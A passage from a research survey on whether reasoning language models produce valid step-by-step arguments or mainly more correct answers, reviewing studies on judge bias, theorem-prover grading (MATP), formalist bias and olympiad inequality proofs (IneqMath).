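Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, tested whether a correct final answer misleads model judges. They took correct solutions to school and competition mathematics problems and damaged the reasoning while keeping the answer. They shuffled the steps, removed an essential step, or deleted from the question a premise that the solution relied on. In a quarter of cases, they had a model replace the argument with a circular one in academic language. Nine reasoning models graded the resulting 1,001 solutions from 0 to 3, and any grade below 3 counted as noticing the flaw.

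Each of the nine models could solve at least 94.7% of the original problems, and each detected at least 97.4% of the flawed solutions that reached a wrong answer. For flawed solutions that reached the right answer, detection rates ranged from 25.2% for OpenAI's o1 to 83.4% for Claude Fable 5, with GPT-5 at 51.6% and Gemini 3.1 Pro at about 79%. Sun and colleagues call this difference between solving problems and grading solutions a production-evaluation gap.

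Their explanation is that the judge often solves the problem itself and accepts flawed steps because the final answer matches its own. To test this, they took flawed solutions that each of four open-weight models had passed. They replaced the model's internal representation of the correct answer with that of a wrong one, leaving the written steps unchanged. The verdict changed in 52% to 86% of cases, depending on the model, so the answer was influencing a judgement that should have depended only on the reasoning.

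Some of the flaws that the models missed in this study are not invalid steps, however. In one problem, Henry makes a 60-mile bike trip, stopping after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end. The damaged solution goes from the 40 miles remaining after the first stop to a distance of 25 miles between the stops, without showing the subtraction of 15. This distance follows from the question, so the solution resembles chain (d), which skips a step but makes no false inference. DeepSeek-R1 passed it, as many teachers would, because it assumed the student had done the subtraction mentally. Shuffled solutions also contain only true statements, although the grading instructions included a shuffled example with a grade of 1. The models did much better on circular arguments, so the overall figures probably exaggerate how often they accept a wrong inference.

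The bias still matters for comparing models, because reasoning models get more answers right and a judge that is lenient towards right answers will be lenient towards them more often. Some of their apparent lead in validity could come from the judge. Hiding the final answer may not prevent this, because a capable judge can work it out. Shukla, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *A Reference-Free Score for Detecting Silent Reasoning Failures in Large Language Models*, propose taking the judge from a different model family than the model it grades, so that the two are less likely to share mistakes. They have planned a test of this but have no results yet, and using a different family would not remove a bias that all families share.

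Process reward models, which developers train to score steps, have the same weakness. Three that Sun and colleagues tested detected between 42% and 68% of the flawed solutions with right answers. The way their training data is labeled may be one cause. To avoid paying people to label steps, developers often have a model complete a partial solution several times, and label the latest step correct if the completions reach the right answer. This measures whether the model can still reach the answer, not whether the step follows from earlier ones. Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* that such labels can be wrong because a model may correct a bad step later and still reach the answer, or fail after a good step for unrelated reasons. When a step was labeled correct if any of eight completions succeeded, the labels matched human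 ones only 61% to 67% of the time.

### Human graders

Researchers test the other graders against labels provided by people. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) describes human labels as hard to avoid for proofs in ordinary language, because no program can verify such proofs and judging them is often subjective. But human graders are slow and make mistakes too.

Sun and colleagues gave part of their test, using only primary-school problems, to 195 Americans recruited online. They noticed 74.5% of the flawed solutions with right answers and 80.3% of those with wrong answers, so a right answer misled them much less than it misled most of the models. They also marked down 17% of the flawless solutions, and did little better than chance on solutions with a missing step. The 74.5% is not directly comparable with Claude Fable 5's 83.4%, because the models also graded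 harder problems.

Each participant received $10 plus small bonuses for solving three problems and grading nine solutions, which typically took 38 minutes. That is about 80 cents and three minutes per item. At that pace, having three people grade each of 1,000 short solutions would take nearly 160 hours. A reasoning model's working can take longer to grade because it can run to many pages, and grading advanced mathematics requires experts.

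Wu and colleagues did use experts, three for each solution, and gave them reference solutions. They kept a label only if all three experts found no error or if at least two located an error within two steps of each other. Among the flawed solutions to school-level problems that met this standard, all three experts agreed on the error in 77%, and only two agreed in the rest. Experts must disagree more often than this, because Wu and colleagues had already discarded the cases with greater disagreement.

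The most efficient way to use experts is to save them for the difficult cases. Wu and colleagues ran their judge several times on each solution and sent experts mainly the solutions on which its verdicts varied. They collected more than 40,000 expert labels this way and used them to train a better judge. They then applied the new judge to 674,000 mathematics solutions in a public training set, produced by DeepSeek-R1-0528 and already checked for correct final answers. It flagged 53,700 of them. Experts reviewed 50 of the flagged solutions and confirmed a problem in 44, which implies that about 7% of the whole set is flawed. The true share is probably higher, because this estimate leaves out errors the judge missed.

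That 7% is far below the 32% and 52% that ProcessBench found among correct answers to olympiad-level problems. The problems differ in difficulty and the grading rules also differ, so the gap alone doesn't show that reasoning models argue better.

### Counting the steps

Long chains pass the all-steps test less often, as the earlier calculation with 99% valid steps showed. If 98% of steps are valid and errors are again independent, 82% of 10-step chains are fully valid, compared with 13% of 100-step chains. To reach 82% with 100 steps, a model would need 99.8% of its steps to be valid.

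When models write chains of different lengths, the choice of metric can reverse a comparison between them. A general model that writes 10 steps, each with a 95% chance of being valid, produces a fully valid chain 60% of the time. A reasoning model that writes 100 steps at 99% does so only 37% of the time, even though it makes a fifth as many errors per step. The reasoning model therefore scores higher on the share of valid steps but lower on the share of fully valid chains, so a study that reports only one of these figures can mislead.

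Real errors are not independent, because a model that misunderstands a problem tends to make several. If 100 chains of 100 steps contain 200 invalid steps, 98% of the steps are valid. If ten of those chains contain all the errors, 90% of the chains are fully valid, instead of the 13% expected if errors were independent. Researchers can't calculate all-steps validity from the share of valid steps, so they have to measure it directly.

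Some graders score each step between 0 and 1, then combine these into a score for the whole chain. Averaging can hide a fatal error, because ninety-nine steps scored 1 and one scored 0 average 0.99. Taking the lowest score avoids this, but if the grader wrongly gives one step a low score, the whole chain gets that score. Shukla and colleagues propose combining the lowest score with a type of average that low scores pull down sharply.

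Studies also disagree about steps that build on an earlier mistake. In a ten-step chain whose only faulty inference is at step 3, nine steps meet the definition of a valid step, because each later step follows from the statements it uses. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) reproduces a prompt that tells the judge to mark any step based on an error as incorrect. If all the later steps depend on step 3, the judge should mark only steps 1 and 2 as correct. That prompt is closer to a test of soundness than of validity. Wu and colleagues avoid the issue by asking only for the first error.

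### Abandoned steps and obvious gaps

Long chains of thought often contain attempts that the model abandons. The fairest way to check "Suppose Anne is tall; then she is green" is to test the conditional "if Anne is tall, then she is green", which is valid. A slip that the model corrects, such as "17 × 3 is 41; no, 51", is different because the model did make an error.

Wu and colleagues instruct their judge to count a step as correct if a later revision fixes it, and to accept a solution with several approaches if the conclusion is right and at least one approach is sound. This is a better test of whether the model ends up with a good argument than of how often it makes bad inferences along the way. If a 100-step chain has two errors, both in a 40-step attempt that the model abandons, then 98% of its steps are valid, and it fails a test that requires every step to be valid. The 60 steps that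 lead to the answer contain no errors. Reporting validity for both the whole chain and the steps that lead to the answer would distinguish a model that rarely makes mistakes from one that makes them and corrects them.

Skipped steps cause a similar disagreement. A theorem prover accepts a step that skips any amount of reasoning, as long as the conclusion follows and the search finishes in time. Wu and colleagues told their experts to tolerate a flawed step if two or three sentences would easily repair it. Henry's missing subtraction would almost certainly pass under that rule, but Sun and colleagues count it as a flaw.

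### The working that readers don't see

A reasoning model usually produces two texts, the long working and a tidier answer for the user. When Wu and colleagues built their collection, they graded a third text, a short solution that another model, DeepSeek-V3, wrote from the working without the false starts. They did this because the model's own answers left out crucial steps. Their figures therefore describe the argument that a reader could extract from the working. The rewriter might repair a gap or introduce one, so the rewriting can change the result in either direction. For the large training set, they saved money by grading the models' own summaries. Of the 50 flagged solutions that experts inspected, two were correct but poorly summarized.

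Outsiders have little choice about which text to grade for the leading commercial models. According to OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss*, the company does not offer the raw chain of thought of its hosted models, although anyone can read that of its open-weight gpt-oss models. *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning* explains that ChatGPT displays only summaries of the reasoning, while applications that connect to the model receive the full text in encrypted form and can only send it back. Google does the same with Gemini.

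The summaries also vary in detail. In the OpenAI forum thread *Codex, I miss the reasoning summaries*, users complain that Codex, the company's coding agent, shows only short headings, though developers can request longer summaries through the programming interface. One user reported that in a single request, 2,588 of the 3,305 tokens (word fragments) the model produced, or 78%, were hidden reasoning.

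Independent studies of full chains of thought from reasoning models therefore rely on open-weight models such as DeepSeek-R1, which are usually less capable than the best commercial ones. With commercial models, researchers grade a summary or the final answer. Comparing that with a general model's chain of thought is not quite fair, because the general model does all its reasoning in the text being graded, while the reasoning model has already had a chance to correct its mistakes.

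## The view that reasoning models argue more validly

A chain with a mistake in it is less likely to reach the right answer, so one might expect training that rewards right answers to also favour valid steps. The most direct evidence that reasoning models produce more valid chains comes from Zheng and colleagues, who checked 10,830 chains with a theorem prover. On easy puzzles, the reasoning models and the general models had similar answer accuracy, but the reasoning models' steps more often formed a proof.

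### How MATP grades a chain

Zheng and colleagues call their system MATP (Multi-step Automatic Theorem Proving). They gave ten models the same 1,083 puzzles: 384 from PrOntoQA-OOD, 344 from ProofWriter and 355 from FOLIO. The general models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Qwen2.5-7B (7 billion parameters), Llama 3.1-8B and Llama 3.1-70B. The reasoning models were DeepSeek-R1, o4-mini, QwQ-32B and two smaller Qwen models that DeepSeek had trained on R1's output. The prompt showed worked examples and asked for the reasoning first, then "True" or "False".

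A program splits each response into sentences. GPT-4o translates the premises, the sentences and the conclusion into first-order logic in one pass, which helps it use the same symbol for the same word. The theorem prover Vampire then labels each sentence "true" if the puzzle's premises entail it, "false" if they entail its opposite, and "unknown" if they entail neither.

MATP also checks whether the steps labelled "true" are enough to prove the right answer. Zheng and colleagues call such a set a valid proof path. Combining the result of this check with the model's answer gives six classes.

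| Class | Answer | Steps | Valid proof path | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | right | all true | yes | a complete proof |
| T2 | right | some false or unknown | yes | GPT-4o adds "the dog eats the dog" to an otherwise complete proof |
| T3 | right | all true | no | asked whether Fiona is not big, GPT-3.5 shows that Anne is big |
| T4 | right | some false or unknown | no | the 7B model trained on R1's output makes up support for "Sally is a romrus" |
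| F1 | wrong | all true | not used | GPT-4o correctly derives "Bob is white", then gives the wrong answer |
| F2 | wrong | some false or unknown | not used | an early error misleads the rest of the chain |

To test the classification, the researchers took the reference proofs for 200 PrOntoQA-OOD puzzles and damaged three-quarters of them in known ways, such as inserting a negated premise or removing a key step. MATP classified 198 of the 200 correctly, compared with 162 for GPT-4o and 180 for DeepSeek-R1 when used as model judges. The proofs were tidy and written in template English, so the test provides little evidence of how well MATP handles freely written reasoning.

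### What Zheng and colleagues found

The clearest difference was on PrOntoQA-OOD, where more than 96% of DeepSeek-R1's chains were T1. QwQ-32B also consistently produced valid proof paths. Llama 3.1 8B often gave the right answer without steps that proved it. Answer accuracy did not separate the reasoning models from the general ones, presumably because every conclusion in this dataset is true.

Among the general models, GPT-3.5 tended to bring in irrelevant premises, while the Llama models repeated themselves. In one chain, Llama 3.1 8B was still writing "Every lorpus is a numpus" at step 20. The 70B Llama generally had more T1 chains than smaller general models but was less coherent than the reasoning models.

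The reasoning models' lead was less clear on harder material. On ProofWriter, even reasoning models produced some T3 and T4 chains. On FOLIO, the shares of T2 and T4 rose for every model. Zheng and colleagues attribute this increase partly to their own system's trouble with natural English and partly to background knowledge missing from FOLIO's premises.

### The Anne chains under MATP's rules

MATP tests each step against the puzzle's original premises and ignores the reason the chain gives, so T1 does not guarantee that every inference in the chain is valid. Chain (c) about Anne passes, for example, despite its wrong reason for "Anne is kind".

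The proof-path test has a different weakness. As published, it requires a chain to restate every rule it uses. The test goes through the chain in order and keeps a step if the prover labelled it "true" and the steps already kept do not entail it. It then checks whether the kept steps prove the right answer without the puzzle's premises. Chain (e), for example, is "Anne is kind, so Anne is green." Both statements follow from the puzzle, but "Anne is kind" cannot prove that she is green unless the chain also says that kind people are green.

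Whether chain (e) fails depends on how MATP treats the chain's last sentence. "Anne is green" follows from the puzzle but not from "Anne is kind" alone, so the published procedure keeps it. The kept steps then include the conclusion, so they trivially prove it. This table gives the class of each Anne chain with the last sentence counted and with it left out.

| Chain | Closing sentence counted | Closing sentence left out |
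|---|---|---|
| (a) valid | T1 | T1 |
| (b) invents "Anne is tall" | T2 | T4 |
| (c) wrong reason for "Anne is kind" | T1 | T1 |
| (d) skips "Anne is kind" | T1 | T1 |
| (e) leaves out the rule | T1 | T3 |

If the closing sentence counts, almost any chain that states the right conclusion has a "valid proof path", including chain (b), whose only argument rests on an invented fact. The program that Zheng and colleagues ran may well leave the closing sentence out, because they say they delete repeated statements after translation, and the candidate conclusion is in the same list as the steps. Their T4 example also ends with "Therefore, Sally is a romrus". If that was the conclusion to be proved, the published procedure would have classified the chain as T2.

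Leaving out the closing sentence is the more sensible choice, but it makes the result depend on writing style. A model that copies out each rule before using it gets T1, while one that reasons just as well but leaves the rules implicit gets T3. Zheng and colleagues name omitted premises as a common cause of T3. Some of the general models' chains that weren't counted as proofs may therefore be correct arguments that were too brief. A fairer comparison would use the sum of T1 and T3, which is the share of chains with a right answer and no false or unsupported step, however much the model restates.

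The system also deletes hedged sentences before checking, using cues such as "possible", "contradict" and "not necessarily". This could help or hurt reasoning models overall. They tend to write out tentative thoughts, so a remark like "it is possible that Anne is tall" is deleted instead of counting as unsupported. But in a proof by contradiction ("Suppose Anne is not green. Then she is not kind, which contradicts the rule about quiet people"), the filter removes only the second sentence. If GPT-4o then translates the supposition as a plain statement, the prover labels it "false".

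### How reliable are the labels?

For each model, three of the researchers labelled the steps of 20 chains from each collection by hand and compared their labels with MATP's. They measured agreement with macro F1, which scores "true", "false" and "unknown" separately and averages the scores, so a rare label counts as much as a common one. A perfect score is 100.

| Chains graded | PrOntoQA-OOD | ProofWriter | FOLIO |
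|---|---|---|---|
| Average of ten models | 94 | 91 | 84 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 100 | 52 | 61 |
| 32B model trained on R1's output | 100 | 66 | 73 |
| o4-mini | 100 | 100 | 94 |
| GPT-4o | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 55 | 99 | 94 |

The macro F1 scores for DeepSeek-R1, the study's best example of a model that argues well, are low on ProofWriter and FOLIO, but macro F1 can be low even when nearly every label is right. On R1's ProofWriter chains, MATP scored 52 and the two model judges both scored 49. Suppose R1 writes 200 steps, of which 198 follow from the premises and two do not, and the prover passes all 200. The prover is right 99% of the time, but its F1 is about 99.5 for "true" and 0 for "unknown", which averages to about 50. A score of 52 could therefore reflect a few missed errors in very clean chains, or many valid steps wrongly marked down.

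Mistakes of the second kind do occur. In one FOLIO chain, R1 wrote that a pet dog is a type of pet. GPT-4o translated this as "all dogs are pets", which the premises do not entail, so the chain was labelled T2 instead of T1. Such errors make R1 look worse than it is, while missed errors make it look better. The figure of more than 96% is the most trustworthy in the study because it comes from the collection on which all of R1's sampled labels were correct. The PrOntoQA-OOD figures for Llama 3.1 70B are less trustworthy.

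Zheng and colleagues excluded the 32% of FOLIO cases that failed, mostly because of bad translations. The failures were spread almost evenly between the models, with 116 in 355 for GPT-4o and 111 for DeepSeek-R1, so the exclusions matter less to the fairness of the comparison than their number suggests. However, the remaining puzzles are those whose English is easy to translate, so the FOLIO result applies to simpler arguments than FOLIO as a whole contains.

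### A stricter test of the same model

*Dissecting Logical Reasoning in LLMs* (Zhou, Ye and colleagues, 2025) tested each step against the statements it cites, the standard that chain (c) fails. Models had to use a fixed format that names the premises of every step, and GPT-4.1-mini judged whether the conclusion followed from them. Its verdicts were correct on more than 98% of 200 human-checked steps. A step counts as relevant if a later step uses its conclusion. The accuracy column below is for FLD, the formal-logic puzzles described earlier.

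| Model | Right answers on FLD | Every step valid | Every step relevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 77.3% | 13.1% | 33.8% |
| GPT-4o | 58.3% | 7.6% | 56.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 53.2% | 10.1% | 35.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 41.0% | 4.5% | 17.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained on written proofs | 67.5% | 40.9% | 8.5% |

R1 again scores slightly higher than the untrained general models. It is three points above Qwen2.5-7B, a far smaller model that also beats GPT-4o. The judge's mistakes lower all these figures, but not enough to explain why they are so low. If the judge wrongly rejected 2% of valid steps, a flawless 20-step chain would still pass 67% of the time.

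R1's scores of 96% and 13% differ at least as much because of the measures as because of the puzzles. Zheng and colleagues count a step as correct if anything in the puzzle supports it, even if the step only restates a premise. Under Zhou and colleagues' rule, a true statement fails if its citation is incomplete, as many steps in P-FOLIO's human proofs did. R1 seems to be very good at writing true statements about the puzzle but much worse at saying exactly what each one follows from.

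The last row of the table complicates the idea that reasoning training makes arguments valid. Zhou and colleagues trained the small Llama on step-by-step proofs in English, taken from FLD and PrOntoQA. It then wrote fully valid chains three times as often as R1, but got fewer FLD answers right. The Llama had practised on the kind of puzzle used in the test, which R1 had not done as far as anyone knows. Even so, copying good proofs raised validity to a level that R1's training on answers had not reached. The trained Llama also included steps in its chains that it never used.

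### The problem of unmatched models

Both studies compare models that differ in much more than reasoning training. GPT-3.5 dates from 2023 and o4-mini from 2025, and Llama 3.1 8B is much smaller than DeepSeek-R1. Newer and larger models write better arguments for many reasons, including better training text, and Zheng and colleagues saw an effect of size within the Llama family. The fairest comparison for R1 would have been DeepSeek-V3, which was trained from the same base model, but neither study includes it. ProofGrid includes both models, and R1's lead over V3 in writing proofs was large under the lenient checker but disappeared under the strict one.

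The graded texts also differ. OpenAI does not release o4-mini's raw chain of thought, so MATP must have graded the explanation o4-mini gave with its answer, whereas GPT-4o did its reasoning in the graded text.

Turning off thinking in a hybrid model doesn't fully stop it from reasoning. *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (2025) reports results for Qwen3-8B on AIME24, a set of competition mathematics problems. With thinking on, the model averaged 11,394 tokens per answer and got 63% right. With thinking off, it got 24% right but still averaged 4,062 tokens, including some of the reasoning that the switch is supposed to suppress. Because the model reasons in both modes, comparing them probably understates the effect of reasoning training.

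The other option is to compare two models that developers trained separately from the same base, one to reason at length and one to follow instructions. Their later training still differs in several ways, but their size, age and original training text are the same.

### Reasoning models and textbook logic

Ozeki, Ando and colleagues (2026), in *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?*, used two such pairs: the Think and Instruct versions of Olmo 3.1 32B, from the Allen Institute for AI, and the Thinking and Instruct versions of Alibaba's Qwen3-30B. They also tested two unpaired reasoning models, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, and one unpaired general model, Llama 3.3 70B. The models were given 200 short arguments, 20 for each of ten inference patterns, and answered "yes", "no" or "undetermined" when asked whether the conclusion follows. The general models wrote out their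 reasoning before answering.

Standard logic and ordinary judgement agree on four of the patterns. Modus ponens (if it rains, the ground is wet; it is raining; so the ground is wet) and modus tollens (if it rains, the ground is wet; the ground is not wet; so it is not raining) are valid and sound natural. Two others, such as "It is raining, so it is raining and cold", are invalid and sound wrong. Standard logic and ordinary judgement disagree on the remaining six patterns. The last two columns show how often the answers from each group of models matched ordinary judgement.

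| Argument | Standard logic | Everyday judgement | Reasoning models | General models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 + 2 isn't 5, so if 2 + 2 is 5, there is a blue car outside | valid | reject | 1% | 40% |
| You must tell the truth, so you must tell the truth or lie | valid | reject | 13% | 50% |
| You may have cake or fruit, so you may have cake | invalid | accept | 36% | 80% |
| It might be raining or snowing, so it might be raining | invalid | accept | 59% | 97% |
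| You may take the train, so you may also not take it | invalid | accept | 16% | 38% |
| It might be raining, so it might not be raining | invalid | accept | 3% | 42% |

The first argument is valid because "if A then B" in standard logic means "either A is false or B is true". A is false here, so the whole "if" statement is true regardless of B. The cake argument is invalid because its premise in standard logic means "some permitted option includes cake or fruit", which would be true even if only fruit were allowed. People don't normally understand the sentence that way in conversation.

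Ozeki and colleagues measure the preference with a score they call formalist bias. Let $FA$ be the share of the 120 disputed arguments on which a model's verdict matches standard logic, and $EA$ the share on which it matches everyday judgement. Then

$$FB = FA - EA.$$

A score of 1 means the model always follows the textbook, and −1 means it always follows everyday judgement. An answer of "undetermined" counts for neither side. For example, Olmo 3.1 Think agreed with the textbook on about 80 of the 120 arguments and with everyday judgement on about 37, which gives 0.67 − 0.31 = 0.36.

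| Model | No special instruction | Told to use strict formal logic | Told to judge as people ordinarily would |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3.1 Think | 0.36 | 0.86 | −0.50 |
| Olmo 3.1 Instruct | −0.12 | 0.84 | −0.37 |
| Qwen3 Thinking | 0.45 | 0.99 | −0.52 |
| Qwen3 Instruct | −0.27 | 0.95 | −0.65 |
| gpt-oss-120b (reasoning) | 0.75 | 0.97 | −0.01 |
| Llama 3.3 70B (general) | −0.41 | −0.13 | −0.51 |

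Within both matched pairs, the reasoning version leans towards textbook logic and the general version leans away from it. The partners share a base model, so differences in size or age can't explain this, and it is the best evidence so far that the later training moves a model towards formal standards. But the general versions can apply those standards almost as well. When the prompt asked for strict formal logic (middle column), Olmo 3.1 Instruct came within 0.02 of its partner and Qwen3 Instruct within 0.04. For these two families, reasoning training mostly changed which standard the model uses when the prompt doesn't specify one. The gpt-oss models stayed near zero even when told to judge as people ordinarily would.

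Ozeki and colleagues treat the formalist bias as a defect, because an assistant misreads its user if it denies that "cake or fruit" lets you have cake. The bias could count for or against a model's validity, because whether a step is valid depends on what its statements mean. If "You may have cake or fruit" means in English that each is allowed, then "You may have cake" follows, and the textbook translation is wrong. Philosophers and linguists have proposed several formal accounts of this inference without agreeing on one. A theorem prover checks only the translation it is given. It would also accept the argument about the blue car, so a chain can pass a check like MATP's even if it contains a step that almost any reader would reject.

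The everyday labels also have a weakness, because Ozeki and colleagues did not collect the judgements of ordinary people at scale. The labels come from patterns that are well known in logic and linguistics, and annotators with expertise in logic chose the final examples from a pool written largely by Gemini 3 Flash. Some of the patterns are less clear-cut than the labels imply. For example, "You may take the train, so you may also not take it" sounds fine when said to a commuter but wrong when said to a prisoner on transfer.

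The study grades only the model's one-word verdict, not its reasoning, so a chain could reach "no" through a valid argument or a confused one. In one of the published examples, Qwen3 Instruct had to decide whether "You ought to recycle the plastic bottle" implies that you ought to recycle it or incinerate it at home. It gave the everyday answer, no, but its reasoning included the false claim that "P" implies "P or Q" only if P is the only requirement.

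Ozeki and colleagues looked at the style of reasoning in a sample of 34 responses from each Qwen3 version. Two annotators classified each response as formal, everyday, undetermined or mixed, but their agreement was poor, at 0.29 for the reasoning version and 0.15 for the general one, where 0 is chance. Deriving the category from explicit cues instead, such as "if P then Q" or "people would normally take this to mean", raised agreement to 0.48 for the reasoning version but only to 0.19 for the general one. The logic is apparently more explicit in the reasoning version's chains, which should make them easier to check but doesn't make them valid.

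The four uncontroversial patterns are more relevant to the MATP result, because Zheng and colleagues' puzzles consist largely of such inferences. On the two valid patterns, every model scored 100% except Llama 3.3 70B, which scored 99%. On the two invalid ones, which include adding an unsupported "and it is cold", all the reasoning models and Olmo 3.1 Instruct scored 100%, while Qwen3 Instruct scored 95% and Llama 81%. Most of the general models' shortfall thus comes from Llama, the only one without a matched reasoning model, which shows how an unmatched comparison can exaggerate the effect of reasoning training.

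If general models can recognise nearly all of these single steps as valid or invalid, the gap that MATP found must arise mainly when models build a chain. They then have to pick the right rule, remember which facts the puzzle gave them and avoid making any up. The ProofGrid results suggested a similar gap between judging steps and writing them. A longer chain of thought might help because it gives a model room to recheck the premises. No study has yet tested this by checking each step written by a reasoning model and its matched general model on the same puzzles.

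### Valid arguments with unbelievable conclusions

MATP's puzzles are about invented things such as wumpuses, so they also don't test a well-known source of bad reasoning, the tendency to accept an argument because its conclusion is believable. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* tests this with 1,280 syllogisms, half with conclusions that are true in the real world and half with false ones. For example, "All canines are cats, and all canines are dogs, so some dogs are cats" is valid, given that canines exist, but its conclusion is false. "No dogs are cats, and no canines are cats, so some dogs are canines" has a true conclusion that does not follow from the premises.

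The table shows how often two models judged validity correctly, first when answering immediately and then after writing a chain of thought. Qwen2.5-32B is a general model, while Qwen3-14B comes from a family whose developers trained it to write long chains of thought.

| Argument | Qwen2.5-32B, at once | Qwen2.5-32B, with chain | Qwen3-14B, at once | Qwen3-14B, with chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, believable | 100% | 99% | 97% | 95% |
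| Valid, unbelievable | 61% | 93% | 61% | 93% |
| Invalid, believable | 68% | 87% | 91% | 99% |
| Invalid, unbelievable | 98% | 100% | 97% | 100% |
| Content effect | 0.348 | 0.096 | 0.213 | 0.014 |

The content effect in the last row is the average accuracy a model gains when believability points to the right verdict rather than the wrong one. Zero would mean belief has no influence. For Qwen2.5-32B answering at once, the gain is 39 points on valid arguments (100 against 61) and about 31 on invalid ones (98 against 67.5), which averages to about 35 points, or 0.35.

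The bias also appears in the models' internal activity. To find a direction for "valid", the researchers averaged a model's internal activity over arguments it called valid and subtracted the average over those it called invalid. They found a direction for "true in the real world" in the same way. The two directions were similar, with a cosine similarity of roughly 0.5 to 0.6, where 1 means identical and 0 unrelated. Shifting a model's activity along the "true" direction could reverse its judgment of whether an argument was valid. Across models and prompts, the content effect tended to be larger when the two directions were more similar. The researchers conjecture that this may be because most valid arguments in ordinary text also have true premises, so the training data contains few examples of one property without the other.

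Writing a chain of thought greatly reduced the bias in the verdicts but did not significantly change how close the two directions were. The confusion seems to remain in the model, while the written steps keep it from determining the answer. Chains also helped the general model, whose content effect fell by 0.25, compared with 0.20 for Qwen3-14B. With chains, the two models' content effects differed by 0.08. Reasoning training may account for only part of that gap, since the models also differ in size and generation.

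## The view that the gain is mainly in answers

Most of the puzzles behind those findings take only a few steps. Olympiad mathematics is harder, and a model has more ways to reach the right answer without an argument that supports it. The main evidence that reasoning models have improved more in their answers than in their arguments comes from *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models* (Sheng, Lyu and colleagues, 2025), which tested 29 models on new olympiad-level problems and checked their steps as well as their answers.

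### How IneqMath works

An inequality problem usually asks for a proof, for instance that $a+b \ge 2\sqrt{ab}$ for all positive $a$ and $b$. Sheng and colleagues wanted answers that are easy to check, so they turned such problems into two kinds of question in their collection, IneqMath. In 96 of the 200 test problems, the model must find the best constant, such as the largest $C$ for which $a+b \ge C\sqrt{ab}$ always holds. In the other 104, it must choose the right sign between two expressions, or "none of the above". Olympiad medallists wrote the test problems specially, so a model is unlikely to have seen them in training. The researchers prompt the model to give "clear, rigorous, and logically sound steps" as well as the answer.

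Five model judges then read each solution. One checks the answer, and the other four each look for one kind of fault. The table gives each judge's F1 score against human labels (1.00 means perfect agreement) and how often solutions failed, averaged across models.

| Judge | What it looks for | F1 | Solutions that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | a wrong final answer | 1.00 | 57.0% |
| Toy case | a general claim that rests on a few examples | 0.91 | 59.7% |
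| Logical gap | an important claim with no justification | 0.96 | 85.0% |
| Approximation | decimals in place of exact values | 0.96 | 26.9% |
| Calculation | arithmetic mistakes | 0.80 | 6.8% |

A solution is fully correct only if it passes all five judges. On 80 solutions labelled by people, the judges' average F1 score is 0.93, or 0.91 without the answer judge, whose task is much easier. Sheng and colleagues also tried a single judge that looked for everything at once, but it agreed poorly with the human labels.

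The calculation judge is the weakest and agreed with people on only 71% of solutions. The paper shows one mistake by each of the four step judges, and in every case the judge passed a flawed solution. In one of these solutions, the model set two of three variables to 1 "without loss of generality" but didn't justify it.

### A right answer from a bad argument

One problem takes five positive numbers $a, b, c, d, e$ that add up to 5 and asks for the smallest $C$ such that

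$$abc+bcd+cde+dea+eab \le C.$$

OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini gave the answer $C = 5$. Its reasoning was that rotating the five variables doesn't change the expression, so the expression must be largest when all five are equal. Each variable is then 1, and the expression equals 5.

The answer is right, but the symmetry does not imply that the largest value occurs when the numbers are equal. For example, $a^2+b^2$ also stays the same when $a$ and $b$ are swapped. If $a$ and $b$ are positive and add up to 2, it equals 2 when both are 1, but 3.62 when they are 1.9 and 0.1.

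A valid proof takes more work. Let $e$ be the smallest of the five numbers and rewrite the expression as $e(a+c)(b+d) + bc(a+d-e)$. The rule that an arithmetic mean is never less than the geometric mean puts a limit on each part, and together the limits come to

$$5 - \frac{5(e-1)^2(e+8)}{108},$$

which cannot exceed 5.

Like chain (c) about Anne, the flawed solution reaches a true conclusion but gives a reason that does not support it. It also shows how a model could improve mainly in its answers. Anyone who has seen many olympiad inequalities will guess that equal numbers give the extreme value, and the guess is often right.

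### How many of the right answers had clean steps

The main results come from runs that capped each reasoning model at 10,000 tokens per problem. The last column is the share of fully correct solutions divided by the share of right answers.

| Model | Right answer | Fully correct | Right answers with clean steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (general) | 37.5% | 3.0% | 8% |
| o1 (reasoning) | 62.5% | 8.0% | 13% |
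| Grok 3 mini (reasoning) | 71.5% | 6.0% | 8% |
| o3 (reasoning) | 37.0% | 21.0% | 57% |

The comparison between GPT-4o and xAI's Grok 3 mini fits the view well. Grok 3 mini gave 68 more right answers than GPT-4o on the 200 problems but only 6 more fully correct solutions. Nearly all of its extra right answers therefore had a fault somewhere in the steps, and the share of right answers with fully correct steps was 8% for both models. o1 gave 50 more right answers than GPT-4o and 10 more fully correct solutions, so its share was 13%. The difference between 8% and 13% could easily be chance, because GPT-4o had only 6 fully correct solutions and o1 only 16.

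The result for o3 is the reverse, with the whole gain in the steps. It gave one right answer fewer than GPT-4o, so a test of answers alone would show almost no difference between them, but 42 of its solutions were fully correct, compared with 6 of GPT-4o's. IneqMath therefore doesn't support the claim that reasoning models reason no more validly than general ones, or the claim that they all reason better.

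The gain also appears to be mainly in answers when measured in percentage points, but not in relative terms. From GPT-4o to o1, right answers rose by 25 percentage points and fully correct solutions by only 5. In relative terms, right answers rose by two-thirds, while fully correct solutions more than doubled. GPT-4o started with so few fully correct solutions that even a large relative improvement added few points.

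The public leaderboard of IneqMath includes later models, and its results are similarly mixed. Kimi K2 Instruct, a general model from the Chinese company Moonshot, has the same answer accuracy as o1 and a slightly higher share of fully correct solutions (9.0%). DeepSeek-V3-0324, also a general model, has 7.0%, compared with 5.0% for the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, though V3-0324 is two months newer. Reasoning models hold many of the low places on the list but also all the top ones. The best of them, OpenAI's GPT-5, reaches 47.0%, while no general model gets above 9.0%.

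As of February 2026, the newest models on the leaderboard were from August 2025, so it doesn't cover the systems people use now, which are several generations newer.

### What the token limit changes

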